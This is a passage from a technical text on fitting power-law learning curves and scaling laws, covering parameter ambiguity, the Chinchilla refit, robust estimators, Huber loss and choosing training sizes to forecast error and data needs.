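where n_min is the smallest measured size, C = a·n_min^(−b) is the removable error at that size, and r = e^(−b), with e here the base of natural logarithms. Increasing c, C or r can only raise the predicted error at the measured sizes. For a box of parameter values, the lowest values therefore give the lowest possible curve and the highest values give the highest. A measurement that lies outside this band is one that every curve in the box must miss by at least the distance to the band. These unavoidable misses add up to a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.

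In the running example, consider the box of all curves with an offset of at most 5 and a removable error of at most 15 at n = 100. Their total error there is at most 20 percent, at least 10 points below the measured 30 percent. If the search has already found a better fit, it can discard the entire box. Otherwise it cuts the box in half and examines both halves. It stops when the best fit so far is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound. A variant finds the highest and lowest forecasts at a target size among all fits within the tolerance by examining the boxes with the most extreme forecasts first.

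Mlodozeniec and Frei demonstrated the effect on ten artificial measurements with 2 percent noise, spread over a 10,000-fold range of compute. Two power laws with an offset fitted these data almost equally well, with fitting losses that differed by less than 0.12 percent. At 300 times the largest measured compute, the two curves differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss. All fits with a fitting loss within 1 percent of the best predicted a loss between 0.12 and 0.24 at that scale.

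This case was designed to be ambiguous. The data came from two joined power laws, with exponents of 0.47 and 0.33 and no offset. The true loss at the target is about 0.045, far below the lowest near-optimal forecast. The band covers every good fit of the chosen formula, but the true loss can fall outside it if that formula is wrong. The band also does not represent measurement noise, since new noisy measurements would produce a different band.

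They then turned to four published collections of language-model runs:

| Collection | Runs in the fit |
|---|---|
| Chinchilla, read from published plots | 123 |
| Meta's Llama 3, read from published plots | 133 |
| Apple's models trained on the DCLM text collection | 149 |
| Delphi, an open set of models | 81 |

For each collection, they fitted the five-parameter scaling law in the usual way, from 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other parameters that fitted the runs at least as well and gave the highest or lowest forecast at 300 times the largest computation. The computation needed for a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the collection.

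Part of the spread in these ranges reflects poor optimization rather than ambiguous data, because the usual fits had losses between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum. On the Llama 3 runs, 32 starting points even led to a better fit than 3,125 did. But the full ranges can only be wider, because Mlodozeniec and Frei used a local search to find the extremes. An exhaustive search over five parameters at such tight tolerances would have taken too much compute.

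Disagreements also look larger when measured as ratios of computation than as differences in loss, because on a nearly flat curve a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in computation. The three curves at the start of this section reach 15.6 percent error at about 940, 1,270 and 6,400 examples, a sevenfold range.

### The published parameters of Chinchilla

The 2022 Chinchilla study published a scaling law with an offset of 1.69, and many researchers reused its parameters. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper, reading model size and computation from each point's position and loss from its color. They excluded five runs with very little data for their model size and fitted the law to the other 240.

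| Parameter | Published | Refitted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 1.69 | 1.82 | 0.03 |
| Data amplitude | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| Data exponent | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |

The amplitude is five times as large, yet the two laws behave very similarly within the range of the data, from 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their model-size terms are almost the same, so we need to compare only the offset plus the data term.

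| Training tokens | Published | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.275 | 2.276 |
| 100 billion | 1.995 | 2.015 |
| 10 trillion | 1.775 | 1.854 |
| Unlimited | 1.693 | 1.817 |

The pattern of the three curves recurs here with hundreds of runs, but these runs were enough to distinguish between the two offsets. The published offset lies about four standard errors below the refitted one. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the original team confirmed that its optimizer had stopped too early. The team had averaged the fitting loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made the values small enough to pass the program's convergence test too soon. The team also rounded the data exponent to 0.28 in the main text, which alone inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

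A nearly flat fitting loss makes such a mistake easy to overlook, as *Skaling* also warns. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) found that the five-parameter fit runs into numerical problems even with noise-free data, and recommends searching only over the two exponents and computing the other three parameters by linear regression. This makes the minimum easier to find but no sharper, so it doesn't narrow the range of offsets that noisy data allow.

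The early stop also made the margin of error misleadingly narrow. The Chinchilla study gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast the best model size grows with computation. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80 percent interval about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times as wide, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the published one would require about 600,000 runs. The Chinchilla study had used the bootstrap, which repeats the fit on random resamples of the runs and measures how much the results vary, but the results hardly varied because the optimizer hardly moved from its starting point. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again and obtained an interval 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the very narrow interval by using a common shortcut, starting every resampled fit from the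 solution for the full data.

The law's published parameters imply that a model should train on about 70 tokens per weight, but the team trained Chinchilla on 20, in line with the results of its two other methods. The refitted law also gives about 20, but for training runs of 10^26 operations or more, it is compatible with anything from 4 to 40.

The offset estimate was not robust even with 240 runs. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, which made up only 2% of the data, the offset rose from 1.82 to 1.89, more than two of the standard errors first estimated for it. The data exponent rose from 0.37 to 0.45 and the data amplitude from 2,085 to 12,530.

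### Do steep curves have high offsets?

Hoiem and colleagues noticed a link between large exponents and large offsets, but it does not always hold. In 1993, Cortes and colleagues reported that harder tasks had higher offsets and smaller exponents.

Across the 13 single networks that Hoiem and colleagues trained in full on CIFAR-100, the correlation between exponent and offset is 0.90. A positive correlation is expected if a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in the other when the curve is fitted. For example, the study's pretrained ResNet-18 had fitted errors of 43.5 percent at 25 images per class and 18.9 percent at 400. A curve through these two points has an offset of −7.2 percent if the exponent is 0.24, and 15.1 percent if it is 0.73. Networks in the study with exactly these exponents and broadly similar errors have offsets of −5.6 and 15.8 percent. Networks with similar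 errors at both ends of the measured range must show this correlation, whether their exponents differ because of how they learn or because of noise.

Hoiem and colleagues also fitted each curve to its three largest training sizes with the exponent fixed at 0.5. This raised the offset from 13.5 to 23.1 percent for a ResNet-50 and from 21.8 to 24.5 percent for a version twice as wide, both with only the last layer trained. Across the 13 fully trained networks, the correlation between the original exponents and the new offsets is only 0.15. The link between exponent and offset therefore depends entirely on the curvature, which the measurements determine least well. The link may still be real, since fixing the exponent would hide a real link too.

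Two fits to the same network are better evidence, because the network has only one true curve. Hoiem and colleagues list two fits with identical settings for each of three ResNet-18 setups on Places365. The fits probably differ because one leaves out the largest training size.

| Setup | Smaller exponent and its offset | Larger exponent and its offset |
|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 0.26, 33.2 | 0.28, 35.8 |
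| Pretrained, all weights trained | 0.22, 35.7 | 0.28, 40.9 |
| Pretrained, last layer trained | 0.38, 54.4 | 0.43, 55.6 |

In all three setups, the larger exponent comes with the larger offset. Learning cannot explain these differences, and in the second setup the offsets differ by more than 5 points.

If the link is mainly a by-product of fitting, it should weaken when the measurements extend to where the curve levels off. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (Ding, 2026) allows a rough check. Ding had 127 graduate students train simpler models, such as decision-tree ensembles, on tabular data. He fitted a power law with an offset to seven training sizes per curve, the largest 100 times the smallest. Error was the share of pairs with one example from each category that the model ranked in the wrong order.

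On two data sets with about 45,000 rows each, one on income and one on bank marketing, most of the curves had nearly reached their offsets. On the income data, the model with the smallest exponent, 0.44, had the highest offset, 0.102. On the bank marketing data, offsets tended to rise with the exponents, but only from 0.06 to 0.10 while the exponents ranged from 0.27 to 1.05. The link between exponent and offset is stronger among Ding's smaller data sets. His program did not allow negative offsets, and in a table of 26 fits with offsets below 0.15, seven had offsets of exactly zero, mostly on data sets with at most 1,000 rows. Those seven have a median exponent of 0.19, compared with 0.50 for the others. Eight curves from four kinds of model are weak evidence about deep networks, but together with the repeated fits they suggest that much of the positive link comes from the fitting.

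The negative link that Cortes and colleagues found needs another explanation, because compensation would push it toward positive. Their method also avoids most of the compensation by using the training error, the error on the examples the model learned from. They assumed that the test error approaches the offset from above as c + a·n^(−b), while the training error approaches it from below as c − a·n^(−b). The two errors then always sum to 2c, and their difference is 2a·n^(−b), which is a straight line on a log-log plot. If the running example followed this pattern, its training error would be 5 percent at 1,600 examples and 7.5 percent at 6,400. Adding these to the test errors of 15 and 12.5 percent gives 20 percent both times, so the offset is half that, or 10 percent.

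Cortes and colleagues observed the negative link in classifiers with 256 inputs on three tasks, and suspected that the limited number of inputs caused it. The link may well be a real property of those classifiers. The method is of little help with a modern network that memorizes its training set, because the training error is then zero at every training set size and the sum of the two errors is the test error, which keeps falling.

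## Fitting the curve so that noise distorts it less

Researchers call a fit "robust" when outliers, such as one failed training run, hardly move the curve. They also use the word for a fit that is stable under resampling, meaning that new random training sets would give nearly the same curve. A fit can also tolerate a wrong formula, so that its forecasts remain reasonable even if the learning curve departs from a power law at some training sizes. Improving one of these properties can weaken another. For example, fixing the exponent at 0.5 makes the fitted curve much more stable but makes the formula wrong for any network with a different exponent.

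It is hard to make a fit resistant to outliers with few measurements. Suppose a researcher in the running example fits all three parameters by least squares to single runs at 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples. If one measurement is slightly wrong, the curve shifts toward it. The gaps between the curve and the four measurements are then in a ratio of about 1:4:5:2, whichever measurement is wrong. An error of 1 point at 400 examples leaves a gap of only 0.1 points there and 0.2 points at 200. A rule that discards the worst-fitting run would therefore always discard the one at 200 examples. Detecting a bad run requires repeated runs at the same size.

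### The estimator of Hoiem and colleagues

Hoiem and colleagues designed their estimator for a small number of runs, spread unevenly over the training sizes. On CIFAR-100 they usually trained 16 networks on 25 images per class, 8 on 50, 4 on 100, 2 on 200 and 1 on 400, using separate images for each network with the same training size.

They begin with the noise. The variance of the measured error at training size n is

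σ²(n) = σ₀² + s²/n

where σ₀² comes from the random initial weights and the randomness of training, and s²/n comes from the random choice of examples. Estimating the variance separately at each size would not work, because with two runs the standard error of the estimate is as large as the variance itself, and one run gives no estimate at all. Hoiem and colleagues therefore set σ₀² to 0.02 for every curve, which is a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, and fit the single number s² to all the runs on a curve. They checked this form against the average variances of many networks on CIFAR-100.

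Each run then gets the weight 1/(F·σ²), where F is the number of runs at its training size. The table shows how this weighting would divide the total weight among the sizes if s² were 20, compared with two simpler schemes.

| Images per class | Runs | Equal weights | 1/σ² | 1/(F·σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 52% | 22% | 4% |
| 50 | 8 | 26% | 22% | 8% |
| 100 | 4 | 13% | 21% | 15% |
| 200 | 2 | 6% | 19% | 27% |
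| 400 | 1 | 3% | 16% | 46% |

If the formula is correct, weights of 1/σ² give the least noisy curve. Dividing these weights by F shifts weight from the small training sizes, where the power law is least reliable, to the large ones. This makes the fit less sensitive to a wrong formula but more sensitive to outliers, because nearly half the weight is now on one run, with no other run to check it against.

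For any fixed exponent b, weighted linear regression of the errors on x = n^(−b) gives the other two parameters:

a = Σw(x − x̄)(e − ē) / Σw(x − x̄)², c = ē − a·x̄

where w is the weight of a run, and x̄ and ē are the weighted means of x and of the measured errors. In the running example with b = 0.5, the values of x at 100, 200 and 400 examples are 0.1, 0.0707 and 0.05. The errors of 30, 24.1 and 20 percent lie on a line with slope 200 and intercept 10.

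The program repeats this calculation for every exponent from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. It keeps the one with the smallest value of

G(b) + 5·|b − 0.5|

where G(b) is the weighted sum of squared deviations from the best curve with that exponent. If the variance model is right, noise adds up to about 1 to this sum for each training size. An exponent of 0.3 incurs a penalty of 1, so several sizes that clearly contradict 0.5 can easily outweigh the penalty.

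With very few training set sizes, however, the penalty can determine the result. Suppose the true exponent is 0.3, and single runs at 100, 200 and 400 examples happen to fall exactly on the true curve, with errors of 30, 24.5 and 20 percent. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.43 points, as in the earlier calculations, the best curve with an exponent of 0.5 has a G of only 0.4. The program therefore returns an exponent of exactly 0.5 and an offset of 10.2 percent, although the true offset is 0.6 percent.

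Finally, the estimator gives a 95 percent confidence band. With b fixed, c and a are weighted sums of the measured errors, so their variances and covariance follow from the variance model. The band extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the curve, with the squared standard error at size n given by

var(c) + 2·n^(−b)·cov(c, a) + n^(−2b)·var(a)

Hoiem and colleagues state that the band holds for a given exponent, so it leaves out the uncertainty in the exponent itself, which is usually the larger part of the total. In the running example, with single runs at 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples, the standard error of the forecast for 1,600 examples is 0.5 points with the exponent fixed and 1.3 points with it fitted. The standard error of the offset rises from 0.6 to 3.8 points when the exponent is fitted, so the band is about six times too narrow to serve as a margin of error for the offset.

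### How well the estimator predicts and how much it varies

Hoiem and colleagues tested the method on 16 CIFAR-100 classifiers with different designs. They left out each of the five training sizes in turn and predicted the average error at that size from the errors at the other four. The table gives the root-mean-square prediction error in percentage points. The last two rows use the weights 1/(F·σ²).

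| Fit | 25 left out | 400 left out | Average over all five sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 1/(F·σ²) | 2.40 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| Weights 1/σ² | 2.38 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Equal weights | 2.66 | 1.26 | 1.21 |
| Exponent fixed at 0.5 | 3.41 | 1.21 | 1.42 |
| Free exponent and an extra term in n^(−2b) | 3.46 | 1.00 | 1.30 |

The estimator did better than versions with equal weights (p = 0.008) or a fixed exponent (p < 0.001). The evidence for dividing by F is weaker (p = 0.06). The formula with an extra term fit the measured points slightly better than the plain power law with an offset, but predicted the missing points less well.

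Three of the five predictions averaged in the last column are interpolations, and the largest errors occur when the curve is extended backward to 25 images per class. Only the predictions at 400 images test a forecast for more data. The estimator's advantage is larger there than in the average, with an error about a third lower than with equal weights, but the extrapolation factor is only 2.

Hoiem and colleagues separately tested the stability of the fit with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on Places365. They estimated the mean and standard deviation of the error at 50, 100, 200 and 400 images per class. They then drew one random value from a normal distribution at each size, fitted a curve to the four values, and repeated this 100 times. The offset varied widely, but the error at 400 images and the slope of the curve there were stable. Of the four formulas they compared, the power law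 with an offset came closest to the measured errors at 25 and 1,600 images. Simulated normal noise rarely produces outliers, so the experiment doesn't show how a failed run would affect the fit.

They suggest from these results that four networks, one each trained on the full data set, a half, a quarter and an eighth of it, may be enough for a routine comparison. Detecting fine differences would take more networks.

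### Data reliance

Since the fitted parameters are unstable, Hoiem and colleagues summarize a curve by its error at a chosen training size and its data reliance there, which is

2ab·n^(−b) = 2b·(e(n) − c)

Data reliance is the slope of the curve when the error is plotted against n^(−0.5), multiplied by n^(−0.5) so that it is in percentage points. Extending the curve along this slope gives an approximate error for d times as much data:

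e(dn) ≈ e(n) + (1/√d − 1) × data reliance

Under the approximation, four times as much data lowers the error by half the data reliance, unlimited data lowers it by the full data reliance, and a quarter of the data raises it by the full data reliance. In the running example, the error at 400 examples is 20 percent and the data reliance is 10 points, so the approximation gives an error of 15 percent at 1,600 examples and 10 percent with unlimited data. Both values are exact because the exponent is 0.5.

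The next table returns to the three curves that pass through 30 percent at 100 examples and 20 percent at 400.

| | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.6 | 10 | 15.1 |
| Data reliance at 400 | 11.6 | 10 | 7.9 |
| Data reliance at 200 | 14.3 | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Error at 1,600, from the curve | 13.4 | 15 | 16.7 |
| Error at 1,600, from data reliance at 400 | 14.2 | 15 | 16.1 |

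The offsets span 14.5 points, but the data reliances at 400 examples span only 3.7. Data reliance is twice the product of the exponent and the removable part of the error, and mistakes in these two factors largely cancel. The offset is the measured error minus the removable part, so any mistake in the removable part changes the offset by the same amount. With single runs at 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples and the same noise as before, data reliance at 400 has a standard error of 1.4 points, compared with 3.8 for the offset.

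Estimates of data reliance are most stable in the middle of the measured range, where measurements on both sides determine the slope. Hoiem and colleagues usually report data reliance at the largest training size, where the estimate is more useful for planning but less precise.

The approximation assumes an exponent of 0.5 for every curve beyond the chosen size, which brings the forecasts closer together. At 1,600 examples, it overestimates the error for the curve with the smaller exponent and underestimates it for the curve with the larger one. This bias is small for a modest extrapolation factor but matters more over a long range, and the error minus the data reliance is not a reliable estimate of the offset.

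Data reliance also changed little when Hoiem and colleagues refitted their curves to the three largest training sizes with an exponent of 0.5. The new fits differed from the full fits by 0.42 points (root mean square) in error at 400 images and by 0.95 points in data reliance. For a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, the offset changed from −2.2 to 9.2 percent, but the error at 400 images changed only from 27.7 to 27.8 percent and the data reliance from 20.9 to 18.6 points.

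### Huber loss on logarithms

Researchers who fit scaling laws for language models mostly use a Huber loss on the logarithm of the loss, as Mlodozeniec and Frei note. If r is the logarithm of the predicted value minus the logarithm of the measured value, each run contributes

r²/2 if |r| ≤ δ, and δ·(|r| − δ/2) otherwise

to the total that the program minimizes. Beyond the threshold δ, a run's pull on the curve stops increasing.

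The effect of the Huber loss depends on its threshold. The Chinchilla study, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), used 0.001, while *Practical Scaling Laws* and *Skaling* use 0.05. In the running example, the error at 400 examples is 20 percent, so a threshold of 0.001 corresponds to only 0.02 percentage points. With noise of 0.43 points, nearly every run deviates from the curve by more than that, and the fit in effect minimizes absolute deviations. A threshold of 0.05 corresponds to one point, so the fit is close to ordinary least squares on the logarithms. The smaller threshold is less extreme for language models, whose losses vary much less between runs.

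Some researchers let the data determine the threshold. Barkeshli and colleagues, who applied the Huber loss to the losses themselves, used a rule that sets the threshold to the standard deviation of the noise when the measurements are pure noise, and makes it large when noise is small. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) compared thresholds from 0.01 down to 0.000001 by R², the share of the variation that a fit explains, and chose 0.001. Even with this threshold, the study had to exclude the runs on 0.7 and 1.3 billion tokens by hand, because their loss was still falling when training ended and including them made the fit unstable.

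A Huber loss reduces the influence of any run far from the curve, whether the run failed or the formula is wrong. In the Chinchilla study, runs with little computation fit worse than the others, and the loss treated them as outliers. The fitted law therefore followed the larger runs and gave smaller optimal models than the study's two other methods did. This can help if the small runs lie outside the power-law region. But in learning curves like those of Hoiem and colleagues, most runs are at small training-set sizes, with 16 at the smallest size and one at the largest. If the formula cannot fit both ends, a Huber loss without further weights would tend to discount the run at the largest size, which is closest to the target.

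Taking logarithms of the errors also changes the weights. A miss of 1 percentage point is 3.3 percent of a 30 percent error and 5 percent of a 20 percent error. In a least-squares fit, the same miss therefore counts about 2.25 times as much at the larger training size, where the error is 20 percent.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla law to the same language-model runs with the Huber loss and with squared errors, then tested both fits on models with up to 1,024 times as much computation. The average error (in units of 0.00001) was 9.0 with the Huber loss and 10.6 with squared errors on one set of held-out runs, and 9.8 and 9.9 on another. The two fits also used different optimization programs, and the score was itself a Huber loss, which favors the Huber fit, so the advantage of fitting with the Huber loss is small at best.

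### A formula that levels off at random guessing

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues address the wrong formula more directly. To cover training sets so small that a classifier does little better than guessing, they extend the formula to

(e − c)/(e₀ − e)^α = a·n^(−b)

where e₀ is the error of random guessing and α is a fourth parameter to fit. When α is zero this is the power law with an offset. When α is positive, the error stays below e₀ however small the training set is, and the curve still approaches a power law at large sizes. The fit can then use small training sizes that would distort the usual formula.

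The method estimates the parameters by least squares on the logarithms of both sides. This allows a closed-form solution for all of them except the offset c, but it also favors small offsets. Lowering c makes every value of e − c larger and the values more alike on a logarithmic scale, so the deviations shrink even if the curve fits no better. They would almost vanish with an offset far below zero, so the method must restrict offsets to positive values. In the running example, with α set to zero and single runs at 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples, the expected sum of squared deviations is 0.0016 at the true offset of 10 and 0.0013 at an offset of zero. The fit would therefore often set the offset to zero. The effect weakens with less noise or more measurements.

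Alabdulmohsin and colleagues compared their formula with three others by extrapolation loss, the root-mean-square difference between the logarithms of the predicted and measured errors at dataset sizes left out of the fit. They fitted each curve to the lower half of its range and tested it on the upper half. Their formula was the most accurate in more than 70 percent of 72 image-classification tasks. In translation, they fitted curves to results from at most 256 million sentence pairs and predicted the loss at 512 million. For a model with six encoder and six decoder layers, the extrapolation loss was 0.010 with their formula, 0.039 with a power law that includes an offset, and 0.26 with a power law that does not.

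In language modeling, however, the new formula and the power law with an offset performed similarly. On ten noisier tests of language skills, the new formula tied overall with an older three-parameter formula, but its extrapolation loss was about three times as large on a test of understanding dates. The image results also come from training curves, whose horizontal axis counts the examples a network has seen so far, including repeats. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that repeated examples act like new ones until performance peaks. Even so, these curves have many more points than a researcher gets from separate training runs. With only four points, a formula with four free parameters can usually pass through all of them, leaving no extra points to average out the noise.

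Extrapolation loss is a better guide to forecasting accuracy than closeness of fit, but a researcher can compute it only after completing the larger runs. In the image example, an exponent of 0.24 best fit the results from up to 500 million examples, but finding that 0.40 extrapolated best required results from one to two billion. Extrapolation loss is therefore most useful for choosing a fitting method to reuse on many later curves.

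### One exponent for several networks

When several networks learn the same task, their curves can share an exponent, which leaves fewer parameters to fit for each network. Rodrigo González, Gvinianidze and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Network Design for Echocardiography Myocardial Segmentation and Perfusion Quantification*, did this for networks that outline parts of the heart in ultrasound images. They assumed that the loss of each network follows

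e(n) = (A + B/n)^0.249

where A and B belong to one network and the exponent is common to all of them. They estimated the exponent first, from all the networks together, and then fitted A and B to each network's losses at 500, 1,000 and 5,000 images. The exponent is not comparable to b. If A is positive, this curve levels off at A^0.249, and at large n the removable part shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

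Rodrigo González and colleagues compared forecast and measured losses at 10,000 training images for 15 networks of different depths and widths. The rank correlation was 0.95, but the line relating predicted and observed losses had a slope of 0.80 instead of 1. They conclude that the method predicts how networks compare, not their absolute losses. They also warn that, with three training sizes, noise at any one of them can distort the fit. The forecasts extended to only twice the largest training set used in the fit, and networks that differ greatly in size are easier to rank than close competitors.

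In the running example, fixing the exponent improves the forecast only if the guess is within about 0.1 of the true exponent. With single runs at 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples, fixing it lowers the standard error of the forecast for 1,600 examples from 1.3 to 0.5 points, but each 0.1 of error in the guess shifts the forecast by about 1.2 points. The exponents that Hoiem and colleagues fitted to fully trained networks on CIFAR-100 ranged from 0.24 to 0.73. Part of that spread is noise, but the poor predictions with a fixed exponent of 0.5 suggest that part of it is real.

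If the networks have similar true exponents, a wrong shared exponent shifts all their forecasts in the same direction, so the networks may still be ranked correctly. If the true exponents differ, a fit with a shared exponent leaves out the differences that would make two curves cross.

### Fitting differences instead of errors

The offset disappears when one error is subtracted from another:

e(n₁) − e(n₂) = a·(n₁^(−b) − n₂^(−b))

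*Skaling* fits scaling laws to the differences in loss between pairs of language-model runs. It uses every pair in which one run has at least as many weights and training tokens as the other and a lower loss. It then subtracts the fitted reducible part from each run's loss and takes the median of the results as the offset.

The subtraction adds no information. Fitting the differences between all pairs of points by least squares gives the same exponent and amplitude as fitting the learning curve itself by ordinary least squares with an offset, because the sum of squared differences between all pairs of residuals is proportional to the sum of their squared deviations from the mean. Any improvement must come from how the method selects and weights the pairs. *Skaling* likewise attributes part of the gain to implicitly giving more weight to data at the extremes of the measured range.

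The results are mixed. The next table shows average forecast errors, in percent, for the Chinchilla law and the Skaling law. The Skaling law raises the sum of the Chinchilla law's two removable terms to a fitted power. Farseer and SK-Grid are collections of language-model runs, and "far" means models that are both larger and trained on more data than those in the fit.

| Law, runs in the fit and target | Usual fit | Fit to differences |
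|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, all Farseer runs, far | 2.46 | 0.79 |
| Chinchilla, all Farseer runs, more data only | 1.98 | 2.61 |
| Chinchilla, all SK-Grid runs, far | 5.17 | 3.67 |
| Skaling, cheap Farseer runs, far | 1.57 | 5.87 |

The first result is weaker than it looks, because the far set for Farseer contains only seven runs and forecasts for increases in data alone got worse in the same experiment. The method helped most with the Chinchilla law, whose form does not quite match these data. It made the far forecasts much less accurate with the Skaling law and only low-compute runs, the setting most like extrapolation from a few points.

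Selecting pairs by their measured losses also biases the fit. When two runs have nearly the same true loss, noise sometimes reverses their order. The method drops the reversed pairs but keeps those in which noise has exaggerated the improvement, so the fitted curve falls too steeply where the true losses are close. Using every pair regardless of order would avoid this bias.

### Placing the training sizes

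No fitting method can recover information that the training sizes do not provide, so the choice of sizes matters. If x = ln n, the power law with an offset becomes c + a·exp(−bx). *On the de la Garza Phenomenon* (2009) proved that, for any plan for measuring this curve, some plan with just three distinct values of x, including the lowest, is at least as informative about the parameters. According to *On the number of support points of maximin and Bayesian optimal designs* (2007), the plan that best determines all three parameters together uses both ends of the range. For training sizes between 50 and 400 and an exponent of 0.5, the third size is about 120. *Saturated locally optimal designs under differentiable optimality criteria* (Hu, Yang and Stufken, 2015) developed tools for finding such plans, which for many models need only as many distinct points as parameters.

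These plans assume that the formula is right, that the noise is the same at every size, and that the researcher already has a good guess at the exponent. The 2007 paper shows, for a related exponential curve, that a plan can need more and more distinct points as the range of possible parameter values it guards against widens. A curve with three parameters usually passes exactly through three points, so the researcher needs a fourth size to detect that the formula is wrong.

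Widening the range of training-set sizes helps more than adding sizes within it. In the running example, a forecast for 1,600 examples from single runs at 100, 200 and 400 examples has a standard error of 2.5 points. Using runs at 25, 100 and 400 instead lowers the standard error to 1.0 points, and training takes a quarter less computation.

The smallest training set must still be large enough for the power law to hold. Hoiem and colleagues found that results from training sets with fewer than 25 images per class deviated from their formula.

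Repeats are most useful at the larger sizes. In this three-size plan, an error of 1 point shifts the forecast by 0.25 points if it occurs at 25 examples, by 1.25 points at 100 and by 2 points at 400. The usual practice of training many networks at the smallest size and one at the largest takes little compute, but it reduces noise at the size where errors affect the forecast least.

In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li and colleagues choose the runs one at a time. Their program keeps several plausible fits and estimates how much each possible next run would reduce the uncertainty of the forecast at the target, both within each fit and between fits that disagree. It divides this reduction by the run's compute raised to the power 0.4, trains the best candidate and repeats the calculation. On 65 scaling-law problems, the method did better than classical designs and often came close to the accuracy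 of fitting all the runs while using about 10 percent of the training budget. However, it starts with 2.5 low-compute runs per parameter, which would be seven or eight for a power law with an offset, and many learning curves have fewer runs than that in total.

The researcher should normally hold out the largest size, because the forecast will also go beyond the measured range. Leaving out a middle size tests only interpolation. But a single held-out size is a weak test. With runs at 50, 100 and 200 examples, noise alone would give the difference between the forecast and the measurement at 400 a standard error of 1.4 points. Even a pure power law, which has the wrong form, would miss the true error at 400 by only 0.9 points. A large miss is therefore a good reason to distrust the fit, but a small one is little evidence about a target four or ten times as large. After the check, the researcher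 should refit the curve to all the sizes, since the largest run has the most influence on the forecast.

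## Predicting accuracy and data needs at larger sample sizes

A fitted learning curve can forecast the error at a given training size or the training size needed to reach a target error. The second forecast is usually far less certain.

### From a target error to a training size

Subtracting the offset from a target error e leaves e − c = a·n^(−b). Solving for n gives

n = (a/(e − c))^(1/b)

which has an answer only if the target lies above the offset. In the running example, an error of 14 percent takes (200/4)² = 2,500 examples. The table applies the formula to the three curves that pass through 30 percent at 100 examples and 20 percent at 400, which a measurement at 200 can hardly tell apart.

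| Target error | b = 0.3 | b = 0.5 (running example) | b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 575 | 625 | 768 |
| 16 | 864 | 1,111 | 3,240 |
| 14 | 1,370 | 2,500 | Out of reach |
| 12 | 2,360 | 10,000 | Out of reach |

For a target error of 18 percent, close to the last measured error, the three curves' estimates of the required sample size differ by at most a third. For a target of 14 percent, the estimate is 1,370 examples from one curve and 2,500 from another, while the third curve never falls that low.

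The steepness of the curve against the natural logarithm of n, which is b·(e − c), explains the spread. If the fitted curve is too high or too low by a small amount Δ near the target, the estimate of n is therefore wrong by a fraction of about

Δ/(b·(e − c))

In the running example, b·(e − c) is 2 at a target of 14 percent, so a forecast error of one percentage point causes an error of about 50 percent in the estimated number of examples needed. At a target of 12 percent, the same forecast error causes an error of about 100 percent. With single runs at 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples and the same noise as in the earlier calculations, the forecast for 2,500 examples has a standard error of 1.6 points. That may be acceptable for predicting accuracy, but it corresponds to a standard error of about 80 percent in the estimated data need.

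The errors in the estimated data need are also lopsided. If the offset is 9 instead of 10, the team needs only 1,600 examples to reach 14 percent error, but if it is 11, the team needs 4,400. Some plausible curves never reach the target, so an average of the possible data needs is meaningless, though a median or higher quantile is still meaningful.

When the exponent b is small, the formula is almost useless because it magnifies small errors. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) propose using it to plan collections of satellite images, with b = 0.03. The power 1/b is about 33, so an error of 1 percent in a/(e − c) changes the answer by about 39 percent. They estimated b from three training runs, excluding three others that had become stuck at a high loss. When fitted to all six, the power law explained only 18 percent of the variation. The fit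 also left out the offset c, which the planning formula subtracts.

### Forecasts of accuracy from pilot data

Johnson and colleagues tested forecasts of the error at a known training size. They used eight collections of 120,000 to 3.6 million documents, four to choose a method and four to test it. For each collection, they trained their document classifier on 13 training sizes with 1,079 hyperparameter combinations, and repeated this with eight random orderings of the documents. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the forecasts for the full collection, as a percentage of the true error.

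| Pilot data | Extrapolation factor | Tuned once | Tuned at each size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the collection | 10 | 15.1 | 9.9 |
| 50% of the collection | 2 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

If the true error is 15 percent, a prediction that misses by 9.9 percent of that value is off by about 1.5 percentage points. The averages combine datasets with very different misses. With the smaller pilot and separate tuning, the typical miss was 2.1 percent on Amazon reviews and 19 percent on Chinese news from Sogou.

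Johnson and colleagues eventually wanted to predict data needs, but they evaluated only the forecasts of error. Dividing the relative error of a forecast by the slope of the total error on a log-log plot gives a rough estimate of the relative error in n, the number of examples needed. In the running example, that slope is 0.17 at 1,600 examples, so a miss of 2.0 percent in the error would become 12 percent in the amount of data, and a miss of 9.9 percent would become 59 percent.

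Pilots in medicine are often much smaller. In *In-context learning predicts clinical endpoints from bulk transcriptomes across diseases and platforms*, Wang, Purucker and colleagues (2026) forecast how well a pretrained model would predict diagnoses, survival and other outcomes from gene activity. The model takes labeled patient data as context and needs no retraining, so each point on the curve takes little compute. For each of 64 tasks, they drew five pilots of 30 people, measured the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes with 10 to 25 people as context, and extrapolated it to the full study.

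| Forecast | Mean absolute error |
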